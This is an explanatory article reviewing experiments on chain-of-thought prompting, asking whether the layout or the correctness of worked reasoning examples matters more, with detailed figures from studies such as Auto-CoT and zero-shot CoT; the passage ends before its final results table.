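# Does the format of reasoning examples matter more than their correctness?

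## What a reasoning demonstration contains and the ways it can be wrong

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. In its original form, a person puts a few worked examples before the question, each with its steps written out, and the model then answers in the same way. This can greatly improve accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. Several experiments since 2022 have found that examples with faulty steps still help. What those findings mean depends largely on where in the example the fault lies and how much of the example one counts as format.

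### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It produces text by picking a token, adding it to the end and repeating. The prompt is the text a user supplies. The model uses both the prompt and its own earlier output to produce each new token, so a number in an early sentence of the output can influence the last sentence.

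Finetuning is one way examples can shape what a model writes. It changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its predictions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) finetuned GPT-3 models on thousands of problems with written solutions to make those solutions more probable. A 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote a full solution first, but 5.2% when it was finetuned to give the answer directly, without intermediate steps.

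The other way is in-context learning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes its simplest form as adding similar examples to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, and the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt. There is no reason to assume that a mistake in a prompt affects the model in the same way as the same mistake in training data.

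### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied in-context learning to reasoning. Ordinary prompts at the time paired questions with bare answers. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought (CoT) version first shows that two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Each worked example, or demonstration, therefore has three parts: a question, a rationale (the intermediate steps) and a final answer. A prompt with a few demonstrations is called few-shot CoT. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests.

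Two of those tests recur throughout the literature. Roy and Roth (2016) collected the 600 school problems in MultiArith for *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, to see whether a program could combine two operations, such as an addition followed by a subtraction. None of the problems contains an unneeded number. Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, which has about 8,500 problems that are more varied and take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student could solve all of them.

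The eight demonstrations raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K and from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith. Most of the early studies used this OpenAI model, a 2022 version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. It needed prompting to reason in writing. Reasoning models, which appeared from late 2024, write a long chain of thought before every answer without being prompted, as Lambert points out, so results about how demonstrations affect text-davinci-002 may not apply to them.

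The benefit of CoT also depended on model size and problem difficulty. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when the examples gave only answers. On problems with a single operation, text-davinci-002 scored 90.9% without CoT and 88.8% with it.

They also tested which part of the CoT demonstrations improved accuracy, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Its GSM8K accuracy was 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with CoT. It scored 5.4% when the demonstrations contained only an equation before the answer, and 6.4% when a row of dots as long as the equation gave the model room to compute without writing out any reasoning. Placing the rationale after the answer yielded 6.1%. This last result suggests that format matters, because the demonstrations contained the same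 correct reasoning and only its position had changed. But a model that commits to an answer first cannot use the steps that come later, which can explain the low score without assuming that the model favors a particular layout.

The wording of the rationales mattered less. Two other annotators wrote their own rationales for the same questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. All of these rationales were attempts at correct reasoning, so the experiments establish that putting a rationale before the answer helps, but not whether the rationale has to be correct.

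### One problem in six versions

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and then sells 9 rolls. How many rolls remain? The table gives six demonstrations for this problem. Both the problem and the demonstrations are invented.

| Version | Rationale and answer | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. The baker sells 9, so 24 − 9 = 15 rolls remain. The answer is 15. | Nothing |
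| Invalid steps, right answer | There are 4 trays of 6 rolls, so the baker has 6 − 4 = 2 rolls. She sells 9, which makes 2 + 9 = 11, so 11 + 4 = 15 rolls remain. The answer is 15. | Validity |
| Steps out of order | So 24 − 9 = 15 rolls remain. The baker sells 9. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. There are 4 trays of 6 rolls. The answer is 15. | Coherence, and validity with it |
| Steps about another problem | A library has 5 shelves of 7 books, which makes 5 × 7 = 35 books. Readers borrow 20, so 35 − 20 = 15 books remain. The answer is 15. | Relevance, and validity with it |
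| Valid rationale, different answer | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. The baker sells 9, so 24 − 9 = 15 rolls remain. The answer is 18. | Rationale-answer consistency |
| Plausible slip | 4 trays of 6 rolls make 4 × 6 = 24 rolls. The baker sells 9, so 24 − 9 = 16 rolls remain. The answer is 16. | Validity, at one step, and the answer |

A rationale is valid if its steps follow from the question and from earlier steps and lead to the answer. In the version with invalid steps, every calculation is correct (6 − 4 is 2), but nothing in the question justifies doing those calculations. The version with the plausible slip has one false calculation in otherwise sound reasoning. A marker who looked only at final answers would accept the version with invalid steps and reject the one with the slip. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) also notes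 this weakness of answer-based scoring.

These definitions of relevance and coherence are essentially theirs. A relevant rationale uses the numbers, entities and subject of its own question. The library version does not, though it would correctly solve a question about libraries. Its numbers were chosen to give 15 so that the answer stays right and only the subject is wrong. In a coherent rationale, each step comes after the steps it depends on. The out-of-order version subtracts from 24 before any step has produced that number.

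A demonstration has rationale-answer consistency if its stated answer matches the result of its steps, whether or not that result is correct. The demonstration with the slip is consistent because its steps lead to 16, which is wrong, and it gives 16 as its answer.

These properties overlap, which complicates the experiments. A valid rationale must also be relevant and coherent, since steps that follow from the question must concern it and come in a usable order. But a rationale can be relevant and coherent without being valid. The version with invalid steps still refers to the trays and rolls, uses the baker's numbers, and builds each step on the last. Because validity depends on order, shuffling the steps of a correct rationale damages both. Experimenters therefore cannot attribute a drop in accuracy to order alone unless they know how much invalid steps reduce accuracy when the order is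 intact.

The term "wrong demonstration" needs the same care. In Auto-CoT, a 2022 method that has the model write its own demonstrations, it means a demonstration whose final answer is wrong, as in the slip. Wang and colleagues rewrote demonstrations by hand, introducing errors into the steps but keeping the answers right. Findings about one kind of error may not apply to the other.

Models produce both kinds on their own. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K rationales that ended in a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a miscalculation, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. They also read 50 that ended in a right answer, and only one or two (their paper gives both counts) had reached it by faulty reasoning. In one case, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go indoors, and the rest keep sunbathing.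 The model worked out that the first two groups number 12 each, then gave 12 as the number sunbathing without subtracting. Reaching the right answer by chance is rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that it is much more likely in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

The remaining term, faithful, describes a rationale that reflects what determined the model's answer. The table cannot illustrate it, because the text alone does not settle how the model computed its answer. Suppose a model had memorised the baker problem and its answer, and then wrote out the correct version. The rationale would be valid but unfaithful, because the steps played no part in producing the 15. A model that wrote the version with the slip might have answered 16 because of the bad subtraction, in which case its rationale would be wrong but faithful. Wei and colleagues wrote that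 a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but that fully characterising the underlying computation was still an open question.

### Two senses of format

In this debate, "format" means everything about a rationale except its validity, but people use the word more or less broadly. In the narrow sense, it means layout and step-by-step style, with short sentences, an occasional equation and a conclusion at the end. All six versions of the baker problem share this format. In the wide sense, it also includes the order of the steps, their relevance to the question and a closing answer line that agrees with them. Wang and colleagues use the wide sense when they suggest that demonstrations may mainly specify an output format, in which the text looks step-by-step "while being in order and relevant to the query".

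Whether "format" is used in a wide or narrow sense can reverse the answer to whether it matters more than correctness. For example, invalid steps might lower a model's accuracy only a little, while shuffled steps or steps about a library lower it a lot. In the wide sense, format includes order and relevance, so these results would mean it matters much more than correctness. In the narrow sense, the same results would show that format is not enough, because the shuffled and library versions look right but still lower accuracy a lot. The wide sense also stretches the word, since whether a rationale is about rolls or books would ordinarily count as content.

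### The precedent of random labels

The suspicion that examples need not be correct is slightly older than the work on rationales. It came from classification, where the model chooses a label for a text, such as positive or negative for a review. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of prompt: one with no examples, one with 16 correctly labelled examples, and one with 16 examples whose labels were drawn at random from the permitted set.

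They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and ran each in two ways, which is why their summary refers to "12 models". In the direct method, the model predicts the label from the text. In the channel method, it scores how probable the text is given each label. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, but tested the two largest models on only six of them because of cost.

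Models did better with correctly labeled examples than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Random labels are sometimes right by chance (about half the time when there are two options), so Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task they report for this test, the examples kept 92% to 100% of their benefit. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

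Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with arbitrary English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but hardly at all under the channel method. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, instead of pairing them, the model did about as well as it did with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues use "format" to mean only this pairing, which is narrower than either of the two senses above. They propose that the model already associates, for example, praise with the word "positive" from its original training, and that the examples show which kinds of text and label the task uses.

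Some results differ sharply from the averages. On a dataset of financial phrases, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. Min and colleagues also acknowledge later work by Kim and others, who found that systematically negated labels substantially lower classification performance. Some of the smaller losses mean little because, even with true labels, several models using the direct method did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so their performance had little room to fall.

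Labels are only loosely analogous to reasoning. A label is one choice from a short list, and the model may already know enough to make it. A rationale runs to several sentences, and the model has to write a new one for each question, with different numbers and often a different sequence of operations. A rationale can also be wrong in more ways than a label can. Min and colleagues tested no tasks in which the model writes free text, and only guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary there too.

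## Prompts with a step-by-step phrase and no demonstrations

If a model writes useful steps when its prompt contains no demonstrations, it can't have learned to do so from demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this with text-davinci-002 by removing the worked examples and beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They called the method zero-shot CoT because the prompt contains zero examples. Auto-CoT later used the same opening sentence.

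### Two calls to the model

The method calls the model twice for each question. In one MultiArith problem, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box. The first prompt contains the question followed by the trigger phrase. The model worked out that 2 boxes hold 8 pieces, that 5 boxes hold 20, and that 8 + 20 = 28. Its output then stopped mid-sentence, probably because it had reached the 128-token limit.

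The second prompt repeats the first, adds the model's response, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed this with 28, and a short program took the first number in the completion as the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the second prompt ends with "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program takes the first capital letter. Few-shot CoT needs no second prompt because every demonstration ends with "The answer is" and the model ends its own output the same way.

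Kojima and colleagues also tested the model with only an answer phrase after each question, so that it answered without writing out steps. On MultiArith, the model got 17.7% of the problems right this way and 78.7% with zero-shot CoT. On GSM8K, the scores were 10.4% and 40.7%. On both tests, zero-shot CoT was more than twice as accurate as prompting with eight examples that gave only answers. Eight CoT demonstrations did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts with the step-by-step phrase. Small models did not, as Wei and colleagues had also found with demonstrations.

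Three of the twelve tests showed little or no benefit. Two of these, SingleEq and AddSub, consist of easier arithmetic problems that don't need several steps. The phrase raised the SingleEq score from 74.6% to 78.0%, but the gain vanished with a different answer phrase. The AddSub score fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. Extra steps can cause errors on such problems. In one problem, Melanie buys three video games and already owns 4. The model correctly added the prices to get $22.58, then subtracted 4 for the games she already owned and answered $18.58.

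Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the wrong answers had reasonable rationales. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that it would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house", but the answer key lists "child's room".

### Which phrases work

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 trigger phrases on MultiArith. Nine encourage reasoning, four discourage or misdirect it, and three are unrelated to the problem. The table lists ten of the 16.

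| Kind | Trigger phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Encouraging | First, | 77.3% |
| Encouraging | Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Encouraging | Let's think | 57.5% |
| Encouraging | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Misleading | Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
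| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| No phrase | | 17.7% |

None of the irrelevant phrases beat the 17.7% that the model scored with no phrase, so extra text and a second call don't explain the gain. The phrase has to lead to reasoning, but it doesn't have to ask for it. "First," mentions neither thinking nor steps, yet it came within 1.4 points of the best phrase, or about 8 of the 600 problems. "First," usually introduces the opening step of several, which fits the idea that the phrase works by making a step-by-step continuation likely.

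Scores among the encouraging phrases still differed by up to 33 points depending on the wording. Adding "step by step" to "Let's think" raised the score by 21 points. These results come from one model on one test, so the ranking may not hold for other models or tests.

Results from the prompt that asks for an incorrect answer are hard to interpret, because accuracy is the same whether the model reasoned well and then changed its answer as asked or put the mistake into the steps.

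### Demonstrations from another task

Kojima and colleagues also put CoT demonstrations from CommonsenseQA in front of arithmetic problems from AQUA-RAT, which is multiple choice like CommonsenseQA, and MultiArith, where the answer is a number. Only the type of task was wrong in these demonstrations, since each rationale was written for its own question, unlike the steps in the library version of the baker problem, which belong to a different question.

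| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA demonstrations | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Trigger phrase alone | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Demonstrations from the same task | 39.0% | 88.2% |

(The 88.2% is lower than the 93.0% that the paper gives for eight arithmetic demonstrations in its main comparison.)

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" concluded that demonstrations from another subject help substantially if the answers have the same format, here an option letter or a number. It took this as support for Min and colleagues' view that models use examples mainly to pick up a repeated format. But the borrowed demonstrations added almost the same number of points on AQUA-RAT, where the format matched, as on MultiArith, where it didn't (9.5 and 9.3). The results differ only as a share of the gain from suitable demonstrations, which was 57% on AQUA-RAT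 and 13% on MultiArith. This is weak evidence, because there was only one test for each answer format and the two tests also differ in difficulty.

On MultiArith, the model scored 51.7 points lower with the borrowed demonstrations than with the trigger phrase and no demonstrations. It could do the arithmetic, but the unsuitable examples kept it from doing so. It may have imitated the short verbal reasoning of the commonsense examples, or ended with a letter where the scoring program required a number.

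### How the answer is read off

The scoring program uses only the text the model writes after the answer phrase, and the phrase can influence that text. Kojima and colleagues therefore ran their main comparison with two kinds of answer phrase: one that specifies the type of answer wanted, such as "the answer (Yes or No) is", and one that is just "the answer is". Each cell below gives accuracy without the trigger phrase, then with it.

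| Test | Answer phrase names the type | Plain answer phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% → 40.7% | 12.5% → 40.5% |
| SingleEq | 74.6% → 78.0% | 78.7% → 78.7% |
| AddSub | 72.2% → 69.6% | 77.0% → 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*. The trigger phrase seems to add 42.1 points with the first answer phrase, but accuracy falls by 2.0 points with the second. Zero-shot CoT scores about the same with either answer phrase (54.8% and 52.3%), so most of the difference comes from the baseline, which scores 12.7% with the first and 54.3% with the second. Guessing would earn roughly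 50%, so ignorance can't explain a score of 12.7%. Most likely the model often gave answers from which the program couldn't extract a yes or no. The large gain came from how the program read the answers, and there is no sign that the steps improved them. Kojima and colleagues themselves reported no gain on commonsense tasks, which included StrategyQA.

On MultiArith, the gain is 61.0 points with one answer phrase and 56.6 with the other, so the choice of phrase can't explain it. On Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone, the gain depends partly on the phrase. It falls from 78.6 points with the first to 34.0 with the second.

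Answer format can also distort the scores of newer models, and demonstrations can contribute to this. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct demonstrations from GSM8K, whose solutions end with four hash marks and a number. A program that looked for this ending scored the model at 3.0% with one demonstration and 81.1% with sixteen. When the researchers had the model state the final number of those same solutions, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%. The additional demonstrations had taught the model how to end a solution, while its mathematics had, if anything, become slightly worse.

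### What demonstrations still add

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a related fault in widely used scoring software for GSM8K. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, but their zero-shot prompt asked the model to put the answer in a box, so a correct answer was marked wrong if another number came after it. Few-shot CoT scored higher than zero-shot CoT until they corrected this fault, after which zero-shot CoT scored higher.

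Cheng and colleagues included the words "Please reason step by step" in every prompt, with or without demonstrations, so their study measures what demonstrations add to the phrase. For recent models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, demonstrations usually added nothing, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. This was true for several methods of choosing the demonstrations. Demonstrations written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did better than the usual ones but seldom better than none. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, still improved substantially with demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that for strong models, demonstrations mainly align the output format, meaning how the answer is laid out at the end.

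They then damaged the demonstrations by replacing half or all of the tokens with "XXX", or by shuffling all the words. In most settings, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy hardly changed. A demonstration consisting only of "XXX" has neither correct reasoning nor a step-by-step format. If a model does equally well with it, the model didn't need the demonstration, so the test can't show whether correctness or format would have mattered.

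Cheng and colleagues go further and say that the models tend to ignore demonstrations, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none. It got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, another 92 wrong only without demonstrations, and another 91 wrong only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed whether it got 183 problems right, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

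Pushkin and colleagues compared prompts containing the step-by-step phrase with prompts containing only the problem. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the accuracy of Mathstral-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 83.8% to 86.1%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88.6% to 90.9%. Both models usually wrote out steps even without the phrase. Llama-3.1-8B improved more, from 67.3% to 81.4%. Without the phrase, it sometimes gave an answer first and followed it with a justification. In a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then calculated the correct 15, but still gave 16 as its final answer.

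Pushkin and colleagues also compared two sources of demonstrations. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with solutions from GSM8K itself, well below its score with no demonstrations, and up to 85.5% with solutions it had written using the trigger phrase. The researchers kept only model-written solutions with correct final answers, so a difference in correctness is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap. The style of the steps is a more likely explanation, although the model-written solutions may also be more explicit. The researchers suggest that adapting to an unfamiliar style interferes with a model's problem solving. This comparison is more informative about format versus correctness than the "XXX" experiment, because both sets of demonstrations were meaningful and the model responded differently to them. However, it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single test.

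Examples can also do harm when their format leaves out the reasoning steps. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, found that models did notably worse at mathematics and science with three examples that gave only the answers than with no examples. It hypothesizes that the examples led the models to answer directly when they would otherwise have written out their reasoning. These models apparently reason without being prompted to, unlike text-davinci-002 in 2022.

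### Reasoning models

Reasoning models reason in writing without a trigger phrase, so the phrase adds less. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured the effect of such a phrase on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly.

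With the step-by-step phrase, average scores for ordinary models rose by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). These gains overstate the phrase's benefit, because the comparison prompts forbade rationales, and many of the models wrote short ones when they had no instruction either way. The phrase also made some models less reliable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

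The step-by-step phrase had only a marginal effect on reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2.9% and 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, and the answers took 20% to 80% longer. Demonstrations may even lower such models' accuracy. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in absurd versions of real-world situations, DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every question correctly without demonstrations and 88% to 98% correctly with them, depending on which rules the test had changed.

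OpenAI's advice to developers has followed the same trend. In its documentation for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI warned that examples in the prompt "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it", as VentureBeat reported. It later advised against using "think step by step" with this series of models, according to The Decoder. The programmer Simon Willison passed on a further recommendation to try a prompt without examples first, and to add some if the output has to meet more complex requirements. Cheng and colleagues found that examples serve much the same purpose.

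OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a 2026 guide that uses GPT-5.5 as its main example, recommends stating the goal, the constraints and the form of the output without prescribing every intermediate step. Developers now use a setting to control how much the model reasons. The guide is a company's advice about its own products and gives no accuracy figures, but it agrees with the experiments.

### Ability before any demonstration

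With the trigger phrase alone, text-davinci-002 achieved about four-fifths of the gain on MultiArith that it made with eight CoT demonstrations, and the proportion on GSM8K was about the same. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of this reasoning without demonstrations. This makes it more plausible that a demonstration with wrong steps could help, since it might still get the model to write its own steps.

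But an experiment without demonstrations can't establish that wrong ones are harmless. A wrong demonstration contains errors that the model may copy, while "Let's think step by step" does not. A model also won't necessarily use an ability it has. The same model's accuracy fell to 27.0% with commonsense demonstrations, and to 18.7% when the prompt asked for an incorrect answer. The phrase also doesn't explain the remaining 14 points that correct demonstrations added on MultiArith. They might come from the correct steps, the layout, or the closing answer line. Separating these requires keeping the demonstrations and changing one property at a time.

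## Building demonstrations automatically without labelled answers

Few-shot CoT needs someone to write the rationales, often afresh for each kind of task. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced Auto-CoT, which uses the model to generate them instead. Auto-CoT takes questions from a task, has the model answer them by zero-shot CoT, and puts the results in the prompt as demonstrations. Because it uses no labelled answers, it cannot identify wrong demonstrations with certainty.

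Some of them will be. By zero-shot CoT, text-davinci-002 got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong, or about one in five.

### Similar questions and copied mistakes

Zhang and colleagues first tried two simple ways of choosing demonstration questions for each test question, picking others from the dataset either at random or by similarity to it. The model wrote all the rationales. Similar questions did worse than random ones, at 82.8% against 86.2%, although one would expect them to help more because they call for similar steps.

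The reason lay in the 128 questions that zero-shot CoT had missed. The model still missed 60 of them (46.9%) with similar demonstrations and 33 (25.8%) with random ones. That difference of 27 questions is larger than the overall gap between the two methods, about 20 questions. On the questions that zero-shot CoT had solved, both methods apparently failed just under 10% of the time, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Zhang, the paper's first author. If the model misreads a question, it will probably misread similar ones too, and the similarity search then fills the prompt with repeated examples of the same mistake.

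In one MultiArith question, a chef has cooked 5 of 13 potatoes, each potato takes 6 minutes, and the task is to find how long the rest will take. Eight potatoes remain, so the answer is 48 minutes. The dataset has similar questions, including one with 9 potatoes of which 7 are done. The model misunderstood "the rest" when it wrote rationales for these similar questions, and it made the same mistake on the 13-potato question when those rationales were in the prompt.

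The model copied in a different way on the same potato question when the demonstration was about something else. In that demonstration, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies for a school sale and takes 24 pastries home, so she sold 9. The model's rationale restates the question twice, announces an equation each time, breaks off mid-word, and gives 29 as the answer. With this in the prompt, the model also restated the potato question twice and announced an equation each time. It changed the numbers to 15 potatoes, 8 of them cooked, at 9 minutes each. It then wrote that 8 and 7 potatoes make 15 and answered 72 minutes, the time for the potatoes already cooked. The right answer for the changed numbers was 63.

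The model copied the layout of a failed rationale, including its way of ending with an answer that doesn't follow from the steps. It can't have copied a misreading of the problem, because cupcakes and potatoes have little in common. Format in the narrow sense can therefore do harm, and a demonstration's mistakes can't always be cleanly separated from its format.

### Errors gather in clusters

To check whether similar questions fail together, Zhang and colleagues divided the MultiArith questions into eight clusters by similarity. Zero-shot CoT got 52.3% of the questions in one cluster wrong, against 21.3% in the whole dataset. Mistakes were also concentrated in one or a few clusters in other datasets, and when the researchers changed the number of clusters. They took this to mean that the model lacks particular skills, and they called the cluster with the highest error rate the "frequent-error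 cluster".

The main idea of Auto-CoT is therefore to take one demonstration from each cluster, so the frequent-error cluster can supply only one of the eight.

### The procedure

Auto-CoT builds a single set of demonstrations for a whole dataset, in five steps.

1. Sentence-BERT, a neural network, turns each question into a vector (a list of numbers), such that questions with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
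2. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into *k* clusters, where *k* is the number of demonstrations wanted. It starts with *k* centres, assigns every question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats this until the clusters settle.
3. Within each cluster, the program sorts the questions by their distance from the centre, nearest first.
4. Beginning with the nearest question, the model writes a rationale after "Let's think step by step", and the program extracts an answer.
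5. If the result passes a set of filters, it becomes the cluster's demonstration. If not, the program tries the next question on the list.

The number of demonstrations, *k*, is 8 for most tasks and between 4 and 7 for the others, as in Wei and colleagues' hand-written prompts. At test time, the model receives all *k* demonstrations, then the new question and the trigger phrase.

The choice of question within a cluster affects accuracy even when all the demonstrated answers are correct. On MultiArith, Zhang and colleagues got 93.7% accuracy with the questions nearest each cluster's centre, 89.2% with random ones, and 88.7% with the farthest.

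To pass the filters, a demonstration must have a question of at most 60 tokens and a rationale of at most five steps, which the program counts by line breaks. For arithmetic tasks other than AQUA-RAT, the program must also have found an answer, and that answer must appear in the rationale. The length limits favour easy questions, which the model more often gets right. The answer check is meant to catch mismatches between rationale and answer, because accuracy had fallen sharply when the researchers shuffled the answers among the demonstrations.

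None of these filters checks whether an answer is correct, and the last one misses even some mismatches. Zhang and colleagues use Wendy's case to show why mismatches matter, but the rule as they describe it would not reject it, because the wrong answer, 29, appears in the rationale as the number of cookies.

### How many demonstrations come out wrong

The cluster figures give a rough idea of how many of eight MultiArith demonstrations would have wrong answers before any filtering. If all eight came from the frequent-error cluster, as could happen when a test question belongs to it, about 8 × 0.523 = 4.2 would be wrong. Eight questions chosen at random would give about 8 × 128/600 = 1.7 wrong answers. With one question from each cluster, at most one would be wrong if all the mistakes lie in a single cluster.

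Zhang and colleagues went further and claimed a better than 87.5% (7/8) chance that all eight would be correct. That doesn't follow from their assumption. If every mistake lies in one cluster, the seven demonstrations from the other clusters are certain to be right, so the chance that all eight are right is the chance that the eighth is, which is only 47.7%. In his later slides, Zhang leaves out the percentage and describes one mistake in eight as the extreme case, which the assumption does support.

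The assumption that one cluster holds all the mistakes is too generous. At a 52.3% error rate, a cluster would need about 245 questions, or 41% of the dataset, to hold all 128. If the eight clusters were equal in size, with 75 questions each, the worst would contain 39 mistakes and the other seven would share 89. Picking a random question from each cluster would then give 1.7 wrong demonstrations on average, the same as drawing at random from the whole dataset. Clustering limits how many demonstrations repeat the same mistake, but it reduces the expected number of wrong demonstrations only if the bad cluster is larger than average.

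Zhang and colleagues ran the construction three times with and without the filters and counted the mistakes. The table compares their averages with the number expected from a random draw, calculated from zero-shot CoT's accuracy on each test. The comparison is approximate because the researchers counted wrong rationales, while the random figures are based on wrong answers. SVAMP is a set of 1,000 simple arithmetic problems, and in Last Letter the model joins the last letters of several words.

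| Test | Demonstrations | Expected wrong at random | Wrong without filters | Wrong with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| AddSub | 8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| AQUA-RAT | 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| SingleEq | 8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SVAMP | 8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| StrategyQA | 6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
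| Last Letter | 4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Coin Flip | 8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

Across the ten tests, clustering without filters produced about 27 wrong demonstrations out of 69, compared with about 23 expected from a random draw. On AddSub, five of the eight demonstrations were wrong. Filters that prefer short questions with short rationales brought the total down to about 11, so they account for most of the improvement in correctness, though they did little on the two commonsense tests. By Zhang and colleagues' own counts, the error rate is below 20% on five of the ten tests and about 21% on two more, although they report it as below 20% on seven.

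They also published the finished prompts. All eight MultiArith demonstrations are correct, but one of the eight for GSM8K gives a wrong answer. In that problem, Sloane counts 100 customers entering a dollar store on the first day and 50 more than that on the second. The total after three days is 500, and the question asks how many came on the third day. The correct answer is 500 − 100 − 150 = 250. The model works out the 150 correctly, but then states that Sloane counted 500 customers on the third day and answers 500. This demonstration passes every filter because its question and rationale are short and the number 500 appears in the text.

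Another GSM8K demonstration is also wrong. Laurel gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother, which makes 87. The model leaves out the first 24 and answers 63. A third demonstration is about two people whose ages differ by 16 years. Its rationale first gives the younger person's age as 16, but then uses the correct age of 40 and reaches the right answer. In total, two of the eight answers are wrong.

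AQUA-RAT is exempt from the rule that the answer must appear in the rationale, because its answers are option letters. Of its four published demonstrations, two end with a letter that the steps don't support. In one, the model calculates that a car must gain 300 km/h and picks the option for 120 km/h. In the other, it decides that John had 100 rupees and picks the option for 26. (He had 60, which was also on offer.)

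### Accuracy on ten tests

With these demonstrations, Auto-CoT did about as well as prompts written by people. The table gives accuracy for text-davinci-002, and the Auto-CoT figures are averages of three runs.

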